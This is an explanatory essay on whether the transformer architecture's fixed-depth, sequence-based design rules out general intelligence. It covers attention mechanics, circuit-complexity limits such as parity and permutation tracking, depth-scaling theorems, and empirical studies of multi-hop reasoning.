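# Does the Transformer's Feed-Forward, Sequence-Based Design Rule Out General Intelligence?

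## The claim and the design it is about

A transformer is an artificial neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Nearly every large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is based on it. Attention, its central operation, is a little older. Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces it to 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in a University of Montreal laboratory, was working on machine translation from English to French.

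Researchers disagree about whether a transformer could ever have general intelligence, meaning very roughly the breadth of competence that people have. Some hold that the design rules it out because computation runs one way through a fixed number of layers and all input, whether words, pictures or sound, arrives as a sequence of separate pieces. The strength of this claim depends a great deal on its exact meaning, which in turn depends on how the network works.

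### How a transformer produces a token

Each piece of the sequence is a token, which may be part of a word, a patch of an image, a slice of sound or a code for a robot's action. Software splits a text such as "The key to the cellar is under the" into tokens and looks up a vector for each, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers learned in training. It also adds information about position, because attention alone does not account for word order.

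These vectors then enter the first of $L$ layers, also called blocks. A block has two parts. The first is attention, through which each position draws on the positions before it. From the vector at position $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, multiplying the vector by a different learned matrix each time. The weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ (or to itself) is

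$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights at each position add up to one, and what position $i$ takes away is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. In the example, the last "the" might put much of its weight on "key" and "under". The second part of the block, the feed-forward layer, is a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, and the block passes the sum up to the next one.

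After the final layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary against the vector at the last position and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability is high for "mat" and very low for "Tuesday". Software picks a token, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. Each run from the first layer to the last is a forward pass, so a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes. Every pass goes through the same $L$ layers, whether the next token is a closing bracket or the result of a hard sum.

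Recomputing all the earlier vectors on every pass would be wasteful, and the design makes it unnecessary. Positions attend only backwards, so a new token cannot change anything that the network computed for the old ones. The software therefore keeps the keys and values of every position at every layer in what engineers call the KV cache. For a new token it has to compute only one new column: a single vector that climbs the $L$ layers and consults the stored columns on the way. The price is memory. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, whose keys and values have 4,000 numbers each, would store 480,000 numbers per token and 48 billion for a text of 100,000 tokens. (Real models use various tricks to shrink this.)

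The cache carries information from one token to the next, so a defender of the design might say that the network is already recurrent, and in a weak sense it is. But the cache only grows. No later step revises an entry, which is why *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) calls it frozen. It also holds nothing that the text does not already determine. If the cache is deleted and recomputed from the tokens, the network makes the same prediction, apart from rounding errors. In addition, what the network works out for one token at layer 40 can help with later tokens only above layer 40. Mozer and his colleagues at Google DeepMind use this restriction to argue that the design is bad at following a changing situation.

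### Recurrence, and two senses of "feed-forward"

Before 2017 the usual tool for sequences was the recurrent neural network. It keeps a running state and updates it at every step:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state afterwards, and $f$ is a learned function that the network applies at each step. If the inputs were chess moves, the state could be the position on the board. The state stays the same size however long the game lasts, so a recurrent network has to filter information as it arrives. A transformer keeps the whole history and, as Mozer and colleagues observe, often selects the relevant information only when it needs it for a prediction.

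Transformers replaced recurrent networks for practical reasons. A recurrent network cannot begin step $t$ until step $t-1$ has finished, so a text of $T$ tokens takes $T$ sequential steps, however many processors are available. Information from the first token also has to pass through every state in between to affect the last one, and it fades on the way. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the most successful recurrent design of its time, has learned gates that slow this fading but don't stop it. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), training a present-day language model on a trillion tokens would take years with a plain LSTM, compared with weeks for a transformer.

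A transformer avoids both problems because the training text is available from the start. All positions go through the first layer together, then through the second, and so on, so a passage of 10,000 tokens needs $L$ stages instead of 10,000. The design trains fast because it has no long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, but critics think intelligence requires such a chain.

The word "feed-forward" is confusing here because it has two meanings. A feed-forward layer is one component of a transformer block. A feed-forward network is a whole network in which signals run only from earlier to later layers, with no path back. The dispute is about the second meaning. A recurrent network can contain feed-forward layers, and the attention part of a transformer block belongs to a feed-forward network even though it is not called a feed-forward layer. Replacing every feed-forward layer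 with a more sophisticated component would therefore not affect the critics' argument.

The contrast between feed-forward and recurrent networks is also less absolute than it sounds. Mozer and colleagues reproduce a construction from Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) that copies a recurrent network once for each time step and connects each copy to the next. The result is a feed-forward network that computes the same thing for that many steps. A loop therefore adds no special power by itself. The important difference is whether the number of serial steps can grow with the problem or the designer fixes it in advance. Researchers use "serial depth" to mean the longest chain of steps in a computation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

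### The argument in premises

Critics rarely state the argument in full. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A transformer computes each output in one pass through a fixed number of layers.
2. General intelligence needs long serial reasoning, a maintained state, lasting memory, exploration and continuous multimodal input, and such a pass cannot supply them.
3. Nothing that leaves the system a transformer supplies them at an acceptable cost.

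Therefore, transformer systems cannot be generally intelligent.

Premise 1 is close to a plain description if "output" means a single token. *S-AI-Recursive* (2026), which proposes a rival design, presents it as a criticism: "The model itself does not iterate; the scaffolding around it does." The paper also argues that if one pass has to suffice, a harder task needs a bigger pass, which pushes the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the network) into the billions and beyond.

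The argument is invalid without premise 3. A system made of many passes may be able to do things that one pass cannot, just as a computer can sort a list although a single logic gate cannot. People on both sides skip this step. Critics prove something about a single pass and then claim it is true of a chatbot, while enthusiasts point to what a chatbot does and conclude that the theorem about the pass is false. The critics may be right about the pass and the enthusiasts about the chatbot.

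One of the five requirements in premise 2 is enough for the critic's conclusion, provided that general intelligence really needs it and that transformer systems really cannot have it, whereas the defender has to deal with all five. But for each requirement, the defender can question whether general intelligence needs it. People with severe amnesia form hardly any new lasting memories but still reason and converse, and few would say that they lack general intelligence. Blind people lack one of the continuous streams altogether. A critic could answer that these people had years of ordinary learning before the loss, or have other senses to rely on, and that a system with neither is in a different position. That may be right, but it adds an argument to premise 2.

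The argument also depends on what "leaves the system a transformer" means. If adding any recurrence or outside memory turns the system into something else, premise 3 is easy to defend, but the conclusion is uninteresting because the next product can simply be one of those other systems. If every system with attention layers counts as a transformer, the premise covers an open-ended family of designs, most of which nobody has built. The interesting versions of the argument use a definition between these two and specify which additions are allowed.

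### Three strengths of "cannot"

The word "cannot" in the premises is also ambiguous. Its strongest meaning is a computing limit, where no setting of the network's weights does the task. Chen, Liang and Lin claimed a limit of this kind in a 2023 workshop paper, *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*. They treated a transformer as a universal circuit, one that should be able to carry out any of a whole range of operations on request. They concluded that a model whose size grows only polynomially with $n$ cannot perform all basic operators on inputs whose length is polynomial in $\log n$, which is very short by comparison. On this result, such a model fails at some operator, but the theorem alone does not show that thinking requires that operator, and the failure matters less if it doesn't.

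A learning limit is weaker, because suitable weights exist but training does not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for certain tracking problems, a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough for inputs of length $n$. Mozer and colleagues point out that the proof shows a solution can be constructed but leaves open whether a model would learn one. A resource limit is weaker still, because the model can do the task but needs too much time, memory or data. Mozer and colleagues describe this kind of limit when they grant that a model can get past its fixed depth by writing out its thoughts, but object that doing so wastes computation and memory. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the objection more general, stating that the known workarounds "trade the limitation rather than remove it". For example, a transformer that can repeat its layers any number of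 times gives up parallel training efficiency and the guarantee that it will ever stop.

Each of these limits requires different evidence. A single working set of weights refutes a supposed computing limit, and only a proof can establish one. Failed training runs support a learning limit, but never conclusively, since another data set or training method might succeed. Claims about cost go out of date, because a price that was absurd for one generation of chips can be ordinary two generations later. Only a computing limit would strictly rule out general intelligence, though the other two could still be good reasons to build something else.

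Many public arguments against LLMs are about limits on learning and have little to do with architecture. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, divides the sceptics into two camps. One holds that the structure of these models can never represent the world as people do, and the other that the way companies train them keeps them from learning as people do. If the second camp is right, a transformer with better training might overcome the problem.

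### What the claim may be about

"A transformer cannot do this" might refer to any of four things, and premise 1 is not equally true of them.

| What the claim is about | What repeats | What carries over between repetitions | Is premise 1 true of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, by definition |
| A model generating in a loop | The whole pass, once per token | The tokens so far (the cache saves recomputing them) | Of each token, but not of the whole answer |
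| A transformer with added recurrence | A block of layers within a pass, or the update of a state from one position to the next | Internal vectors, which need never become text | Not as worded, though a fixed number of repetitions is still a fixed depth |
| An agent in a harness | Whole runs of the model, with tool use in between | Files, notes, test results and whatever else the software stores | Of each token, but not of the agent's work |

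Almost nobody uses a bare forward pass. A chatbot generates text in a loop, and recent ones write a chain of thought, intermediate text that the model reads back before it answers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* counts this as recurrence in time over the model's own symbols, but denies that it amounts to introspection, because the loop runs over text and has no access to the workings of the weights. The loop certainly exists, but whether it carries enough information for reasoning is a separate question.

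Recurrence can be added along the sequence or in depth, and people easily mix up the two. Recurrence along the sequence passes an updated state from one position to the next, as ordinary recurrent networks do. It is the closer match to $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, but it gives up some of the parallel training that made transformers attractive. Recurrence in depth, used in looped transformers, applies the same layers several times to the whole sequence, with all positions still in parallel, as *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) explains. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses recurrence in depth, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*. If that is accurate, a leading commercial model is already no longer a plain transformer, which uses each layer only once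 per pass.

The remark about scaffolding refers to an agent's harness, the software that runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its notes. Whether the harness's contribution should count as the system's own is debatable. Using paper doesn't count against a mathematician, but if an engineer has written most of the strategy into the harness, then part of the intelligence displayed is the engineer's, and a test result for the whole package is weak evidence about the network inside it.

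### Two definitions of general intelligence

Premise 2 is about what general intelligence needs, but writers define general intelligence differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition considers only results, so it doesn't matter how a system acquired its skill or how much data that took, and an agent in a harness can qualify.

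François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, proposed something quite different in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). On his account a skill, however impressive, is not intelligence. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it had built in and what it has been through. Without its weighting terms, his formula scores a system on a task as

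$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

where $GD$ is the generalization difficulty (how far the task lies from anything the system has met), $P$ the system's priors, meaning the relevant knowledge it started with, and $E$ the experience it used up in learning. A system that drills on a million examples of a task may become very good at it and still score close to nothing.

Learning to drive shows how much the two definitions differ. The reporter for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the system has had more than a hundred thousand times as much practice on real roads alone. Under OpenAI's definition, this difference doesn't matter if the car drives well, and driving counts as one valuable job done.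 Under Chollet's, it matters more than almost anything else, although $P$ must also include the human driver's long evolutionary and childhood preparation.

The requirements in premise 2 depend on the definition of AGI. If AGI means doing most valuable work, as OpenAI defines it, exploration may not matter much, because most jobs are familiar and training can cover them in advance. The harness could provide lasting memory by keeping files. Continuous sight and touch matter only for manual work, so a system without hands could still qualify if desk work makes up enough of the total. Long serial reasoning is still required, because much valuable work is hard. Under Chollet's definition, exploration and learning after training become central, because a system that meets an unfamiliar task has to learn efficiently how it works. A system that can learn anything, but only from huge amounts of data,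 is merely inefficient under OpenAI's definition but has very little intelligence under Chollet's.

People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, calls Astra AGI and had already announced AGI in March 2026. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which built Astra, says that AI only simulates facets of human behaviour.

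### Who takes which side

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who argues that scaling up LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, partly because errors accumulate as a model generates token after token. His new company, AMI Labs, builds models that predict how the world will change under a given action. Chollet, another critic, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jerry Tworek, who also worked there, are nearer the middle. Sutskever thinks that the age of scaling has given way to a new age of research, which implies nothing in particular about feed-forward networks. Tworek once firmly believed that large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was the missing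 piece, but now says that it has not led to AGI and is working on a new architecture, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). The heads of the largest laboratories disagree with the critics. Sam Altman of OpenAI finds it "quite misguided" to bet against scaling LLMs, though he grants that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that call for judgment, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* places Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the same camp. Yet Altman also bets that there is another architecture to find, as large an advance on transformers as transformers were on LSTMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime opponent of the scaling strategy, publicised this remark in March 2026 in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and took it as an admission that the present design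 will not reach AGI. But one can expect a better architecture and still expect the current one to be good enough, and Altman seems to expect both. In February, at what was apparently the same Stanford event, he told students that anyone then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, as The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports.

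## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Critics have their best chance of proving a computing limit when the model must answer in a single forward pass, without writing intermediate text it can read back. It then has the same $L$ layers for every question, however long. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, studied such restrictions long before transformers existed, and since 2019 several researchers have applied their methods to transformers.

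In this theory, a "problem" is a family of questions of every length. Deciding if a string of bits has an odd number of 1s is one problem, whether the string has five bits or five billion. A method solves the problem only if it gives the right answer at every length. A network can therefore fail to solve a problem in this sense and still answer correctly every case that anyone will ever give it.

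### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1, like a committee vote that needs 60 ayes out of 100. The depth of a circuit, also called its serial depth, is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the total number of gates. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that is the same for every input length $n$ and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

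Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, provided that the numbers inside it have logarithmic precision, meaning that each has a length in bits proportional to $\log n$ for a text of length $n$. That is enough to store a position in the text (20 bits are enough for a million positions) but far too little to pack the whole text into one vector. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can assumed infinite precision, which no real machine has. Real models use 16 or 32 bits whatever the length of the text, so on long enough texts they are weaker than the theorem allows.

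Such a proof converts each transformer layer into a few levels of threshold gates. The feed-forward part works on $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$, so a table of all its possible inputs has only $n^c$ rows, and a shallow circuit can look up the answer. Attention also has to add up $n$ numbers, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. $L$ layers therefore become $L$ times as many levels, which is still a constant because $L$ is fixed.

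If $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is as small as most theorists believe, no single pass can solve systems of linear equations at every size, decide whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true, or do general AI planning. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel processing that makes transformers fast to train. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff.

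The result also has conditions that public arguments tend to leave out. It holds for large enough $n$, and nobody knows how large that is for a given model. It is about exact solutions, though theorists have shown that good approximations are also hard for some problems. The proof no longer applies once the model conditions on tokens it has already generated.

### Parity, where counting beats pairing

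Parity is the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious parallel method is to work in pairs, replacing each pair of neighbouring bits with a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they agree. The string 10110100 becomes 1010, then 11, then 0, so its number of 1s is even. Every round halves the string, so eight bits need three rounds and a million bits need 20. If each layer does one round, the depth has to grow as $\log_2 n$ for a string of $n$ bits, and a network with a fixed number of layers cannot use this method on strings beyond a certain length.

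Threshold gates allow a faster method than pairing. One gate checks whether there is at least one 1, another whether there are at least two, and so on up to $n$. In the example, the first four gates output 1 and the rest output 0. Adding the outputs with alternating signs gives $1 - 1 + 1 - 1 = 0$, so the count is even. With five 1s the sum would be 1. This method takes two levels of gates at any input length, so parity is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, and the theorem about log-precision transformers does not rule it out.

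Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, had nevertheless shown that some transformers cannot compute parity. His clearest result is about hard attention, an idealisation in which each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that a small fraction of the input bits can always be set so that they capture the attention of every head. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not grow with the input length $n$. Flipping any other bit changes the right answer but not the output, so on long strings the network does no better than chance. The same argument works for nested brackets, where the task is to tell a well-formed string such as ([]) from a malformed one such as ([)]. Hahn chose these two tasks because he considered them basic to handling hierarchical structure. Evaluating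 a chain of "not not not" is a parity problem, and brackets are the simplest model of clauses inside clauses.

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads the weight over many positions, and Hahn could prove less about them. He showed that changing one input symbol changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the step from that vector to the probabilities is smooth, the network must give almost the same probabilities for a long string with an odd count and for a string with an even count that differs from it by one symbol. For parity, its next-symbol predictions approach chance, and for brackets they stay worse than the best possible predictions by a fixed margin. This limits how confident the network can be, but a network can be right every time while barely confident. Hahn explains that he stopped there because proving that soft-attention transformers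 cannot evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

No such proof exists for parity, because the claim is false. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at any length. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all positions and so obtains $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s and $n$ is the number of positions. Each position $i$ then checks whether $i = k$, which is true of exactly one position. (The numbering starts from 0, at a special marker in front of the string, so this holds even if there are no 1s.) In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs gives the parity of $k$. The network made no mistakes when Chiang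 and Cholak tested it on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

As Hahn had predicted, the network's confidence falls as strings get longer. For even $n$, the score that decides the answer is $\pm 2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ is a constant that the designer chooses. With $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the probability differs from one half by about four ten-millionths. Chiang and Cholak could repair this with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed spread and can therefore magnify a tiny difference. This can make the network as confident as desired at any length, unless the software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as it does in practice. Confidence then still falls as strings get longer, but more slowly.

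So transformers as people build them can compute parity, but they may not be able to learn it. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity instead of setting the weights by hand, the networks did not find a solution, and an earlier group got the same result.

### Five shuffled cups

Counting works for parity because the order of the bits makes no difference. Suppose instead that the task is to follow five cups in a row through a long list of shuffles, each a particular rearrangement of the five, and say where every cup ends up. Here the order matters, so counting how often each shuffle occurred is not enough to give the answer. For example, swapping the cups in the first and second places and then those in the second and third moves the first cup to third place, but doing the same swaps in the reverse order moves it to second place.

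A parallel machine can still merge the list in pairs, because two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. Eight shuffles become four, then two, then one, and a list of 1,000 takes ten rounds. Is there a method, like the counting trick, whose depth does not grow with the length of the list?

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out when such methods exist. They studied automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time and change state according to a table. For parity the states are "odd so far" and "even so far", and for five cups they are the 120 possible arrangements. A theorem of algebra from 1965 breaks every automaton down into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. Often the parts are counters that wrap round to zero and memory cells that can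 be reset. A transformer can imitate each of those in a single layer, and the number of layers it needs to combine them depends on the automaton, not on the length of the input. This always works for up to four cups but fails for five, because the rearrangements of five things contain a group of 60 that does not reduce to counters.

The cup problem therefore falls into a different class, $\mathrm{NC}^1$, which contains the problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to $\log n$. David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five things is complete for $\mathrm{NC}^1$, meaning that a very simple translation turns any other problem in the class into a question about five cups. Evaluating an arbitrary formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is one such problem. If constant-depth circuits could track the cups, they could therefore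 solve every problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$, and the two classes would be equal.

Most specialists expect $\mathrm{TC}^0$ to be smaller than $\mathrm{NC}^1$, but the question has been open for decades. Unless the two classes are equal, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and polynomial width can track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles. This is good evidence of a computing limit, and probably good enough for a practical engineer, but it is not a proof of impossibility.

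### How much depth is enough

If constant depth fails, the next thing to know is how quickly the depth has to grow. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that logarithmic growth is sufficient for two broad kinds of problem. One is the regular languages, which are the yes-or-no questions that an automaton can answer, including parity and the cups. Liu and colleagues already had a similar result, but their construction needed new weights for each input length and some unusual changes to the architecture. In the newer proof one set of weights serves for all lengths. A block of eight layers runs about $\log_2 n$ times, and nine final layers follow. An ordinary transformer, in which every layer has weights of its own, can do with fewer, namely

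$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The formula also gives the longest input that a model of a given depth could handle. A 32-layer model could handle strings of $2^6 = 64$ symbols, which need $4 \times 6 + 5 = 29$ layers. An 80-layer model could handle strings of $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ symbols, which need $4 \times 18 + 5 = 77$ layers. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) With the right weights, an 80-layer network could thus follow five cups through a quarter of a million shuffles in one pass.

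The other problem is graph connectivity, which means determining whether a route leads from $s$ to $t$ in a given set of points and links. Merrill and Sabharwal regard it as the core of multistep reasoning, since drawing a conclusion through a chain of implications amounts to finding a route. Their method starts with direct links, joins those that meet at a shared point into routes of up to two links, joins these into routes of up to four, and so on, so a graph of 128 points takes seven rounds. It uses $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ points, or 32 layers for 128 points.

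By the same formula, 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, and the paper describes this limit as practically unbounded. That may be true of the depth, but the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which makes it impractical for large graphs. It needs about two million tokens for 128 points and around $10^{28}$ for two billion.

People sometimes quote the result as showing that logarithmic depth is both necessary and sufficient, but only sufficiency has a proof. The theorems rule out constant depth, and only if the usual conjectures are true. They don't exclude something between constant and logarithmic. The evidence for necessity is an experiment. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five things, restricted to the hard group of 60. In one series of networks they varied the depth from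 6 to 24 layers and held the width at 512, and in another they varied the width from 128 to 1,024 and held the depth at 6. For each network they recorded $n^*$, the furthest point in the sequence at which it was still right at least 95% of the time, and kept the best result of several training runs. The depths fitted the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n^* - 15.8$$

quite closely ($r^2 = 0.93$). On this line a 6-layer network manages about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer one about 310. Each doubling of the width, on the other hand, added only about seven shuffles. Six layers would need a width of several hundred trillion to match what 24 layers do at 512, if one can trust a line through four points that far. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling of the length is near the 4 of the theoretical construction, so training found solutions almost as economical as the one on paper.

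In this case at least, what the networks learned matched what they could represent, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reason from theorems to trained models. But Merrill and Sabharwal tested the networks only on lengths that appeared in training.

### What training finds

Small transformers can learn to imitate automata on sequences of one length, but they run into trouble at other lengths. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers, similar in design to GPT-2, to imitate 19 different automata on sequences of 100 symbols. On new sequences of the same kind, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every automaton, including the one for five cups. The networks cannot have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences out of at least $2^{100}$. They also had too few layers to go through the sequence step by step. Instead, they had learned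 what Liu and colleagues call shortcuts, which are parallel circuits that reach the same final state in another way.

(This includes parity, which Chiang and Cholak's networks failed to learn. One difference is that Liu and colleagues told their networks the correct running state after every symbol. When they hid many of those states in the cup task, the transformers also began to fail, whereas an LSTM did not.)

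The shortcuts failed outside the training conditions. For parity, a network seems to count the 1s and then apply a memorised list of which counts are odd. A random string of 100 bits usually has between 35 and 65 1s, and a million such strings will almost certainly not include one with 80, so a network trained on them would probably have no memorised answer for that count. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of 1s, and fell sharply when they made the sequences longer than any in training. Scrambling the position labels during training helped but did not solve the problem, while the LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect throughout. The transformers also did well at greater lengths once Liu and colleagues trained them to write down intermediate states and attend mainly to recent ones, so that they worked through the sequence one step at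 a time.

These failures come from learning. Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that the right weights for parity exist at every length, but training finds other weights that match them only on the training examples. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, give a general explanation. If a learner's decisions depend on a quantity that keeps growing, such as a position or a count, every longer input will contain values it never saw in training, and its training does not determine how it should respond to them. One of their transformers reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was at chance by length 50. They add that LSTMs also fail to copy strings longer than those they were trained on, so a recurrent state does not always help. It helped on Liu and colleagues' tasks because an automaton's memory has a fixed size, while copying needs a memory that grows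 with the string.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looks for something similar inside large language models that handle ordinary knowledge. It examines six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families, with between 32 and 80 layers, as they complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono, within one pass. The team built 82,020 such two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model they discarded the queries it could answer by association, for instance if it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". From the rest they drew one group that the model answered correctly and another of 202 to 595 queries, depending on the model, that it got wrong although it gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately.

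To find when each hop happened, they copied the vector at a given word and layer into a different prompt that asks the model to describe an entity. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the vector encoded him. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 model, on queries it answered correctly, the intermediate entity (Lennon in this example) first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the words that describe it, and the final answer around layer 17, at the end of the sentence. The hops happen one after the other, as in a serial computation. But the second look-up takes place in the middle and upper layers, where the relevant fact may not be available even if the lower layers have it.

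The team tested this by rerunning failed queries with a vector from a later layer copied back into an earlier one, which in effect gives the computation more layers. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on the word they patched. Those figures are upper estimates of what the method could achieve, because the team tried every combination of layers, nearly 500 in a 32-layer model, and counted a query as fixed if any one of them worked. Their observation that the first hop comes later in the failed cases is also a little shaky. It holds on average in four of the six models, but in the other two the first hop came slightly earlier.

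An 80-layer network can compute far more than two look-ups in sequence. If the diagnosis is right, the models fail because training stored facts in particular layers and gave the forward pass no way to return to them. Biran and colleagues suggest this may be an inherent weakness of the architecture, but they expect letting the model write out its reasoning would help far more than their patching.

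These models date from 2023 and 2024. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured newer ones in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026). "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, so the model has to answer immediately. The time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 and comparable models reach roughly three minutes, according to the post's summary. An earlier Redwood Research test by Ryan Greenblatt was narrower. It used easy mathematics problems, and the human times were guesses by the model Claude Opus 4.5, a weakness he pointed out himself.

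Three minutes is longer than one might expect from one pass through a fixed stack, though some of the questions ask for facts, which a model can simply know. The horizon is growing slowly, doubling every 246 to 387 days depending on the subject, whereas an earlier study found a doubling every 182 days for software tasks in which models may reason in writing and use tools. At the slower rates, the horizon would take about three to five years to grow from three minutes to an hour. Redwood Research attribute the gap to most gains since GPT-4 having come from written reasoning and not from more reasoning within a pass. A critic can fairly take this as evidence that premise 1 has practical consequences. But slow growth is not evidence of a ceiling, and a test on a mixture of benchmarks cannot locate one.

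### "Not general learners"

Chen and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion from this kind of mathematics. They ask whether a transformer can act as a universal circuit, one that carries out any operation described to it. Besides the theorem about short inputs, they state that a model of constant depth, polynomial size and logarithmic precision cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity $n$. They also state that such a model can still memorise polynomially many examples, which they think helps explain why language models look so capable.

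A counting argument makes a result like the first one unsurprising. Take $n = 1{,}024$, so that $\log_2 n = 10$, and consider inputs of $(\log_2 n)^2 = 100$ bits. A yes-or-no operation on such inputs is a table with $2^{100}$ entries, about $10^{30}$, and specifying an arbitrary table takes one bit per entry. As $n$ grows, the number of entries outgrows every polynomial in $n$, so a device of polynomial size cannot store the description of an arbitrary operation, let alone execute it. The argument does not depend on attention, tokens or layers, so it applies equally to a recurrent network of the same size, or to a brain, whose hundreds of trillions of synapses are far fewer than $10^{30}$.

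How much this matters depends on which operations one wants. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) constructed a transformer that perfectly executes any instruction given as a $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuit. A transformer can therefore be universal within its own class, and the dispute is over whether that class is big enough for general intelligence. One pass is enough for every operation in the class, and the constant-depth result shows only that a single pass is not enough for operations outside it.

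The word "learners" in Chen and colleagues' title is harder to defend. Their theorems are about what a network of a given size can carry out, while learning is about how a system gets from examples to a rule. An older family of results in machine learning, the "no free lunch" theorems, is about learners, and it shows that no learner does well on every problem. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no labellings, every learner is right on 50% of the cases it has not seen. If failing on some problem disqualified a system as a general learner, there could be no general learners. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this average is misleading because nearly all possible data sets are patternless noise, while real ones are highly compressible. Neural networks have a bias towards simple patterns that suits such data. Goldblum and colleagues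 turned tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays into images, gave them to networks designed for vision, and obtained predictions good enough to prove that the networks had found real structure. Their evidence does not show that transformers learn everything people can, but it does show that a theorem about all problems implies little about the problems that actually come up. A critic would have to name a useful operation that people can learn and a transformer cannot.

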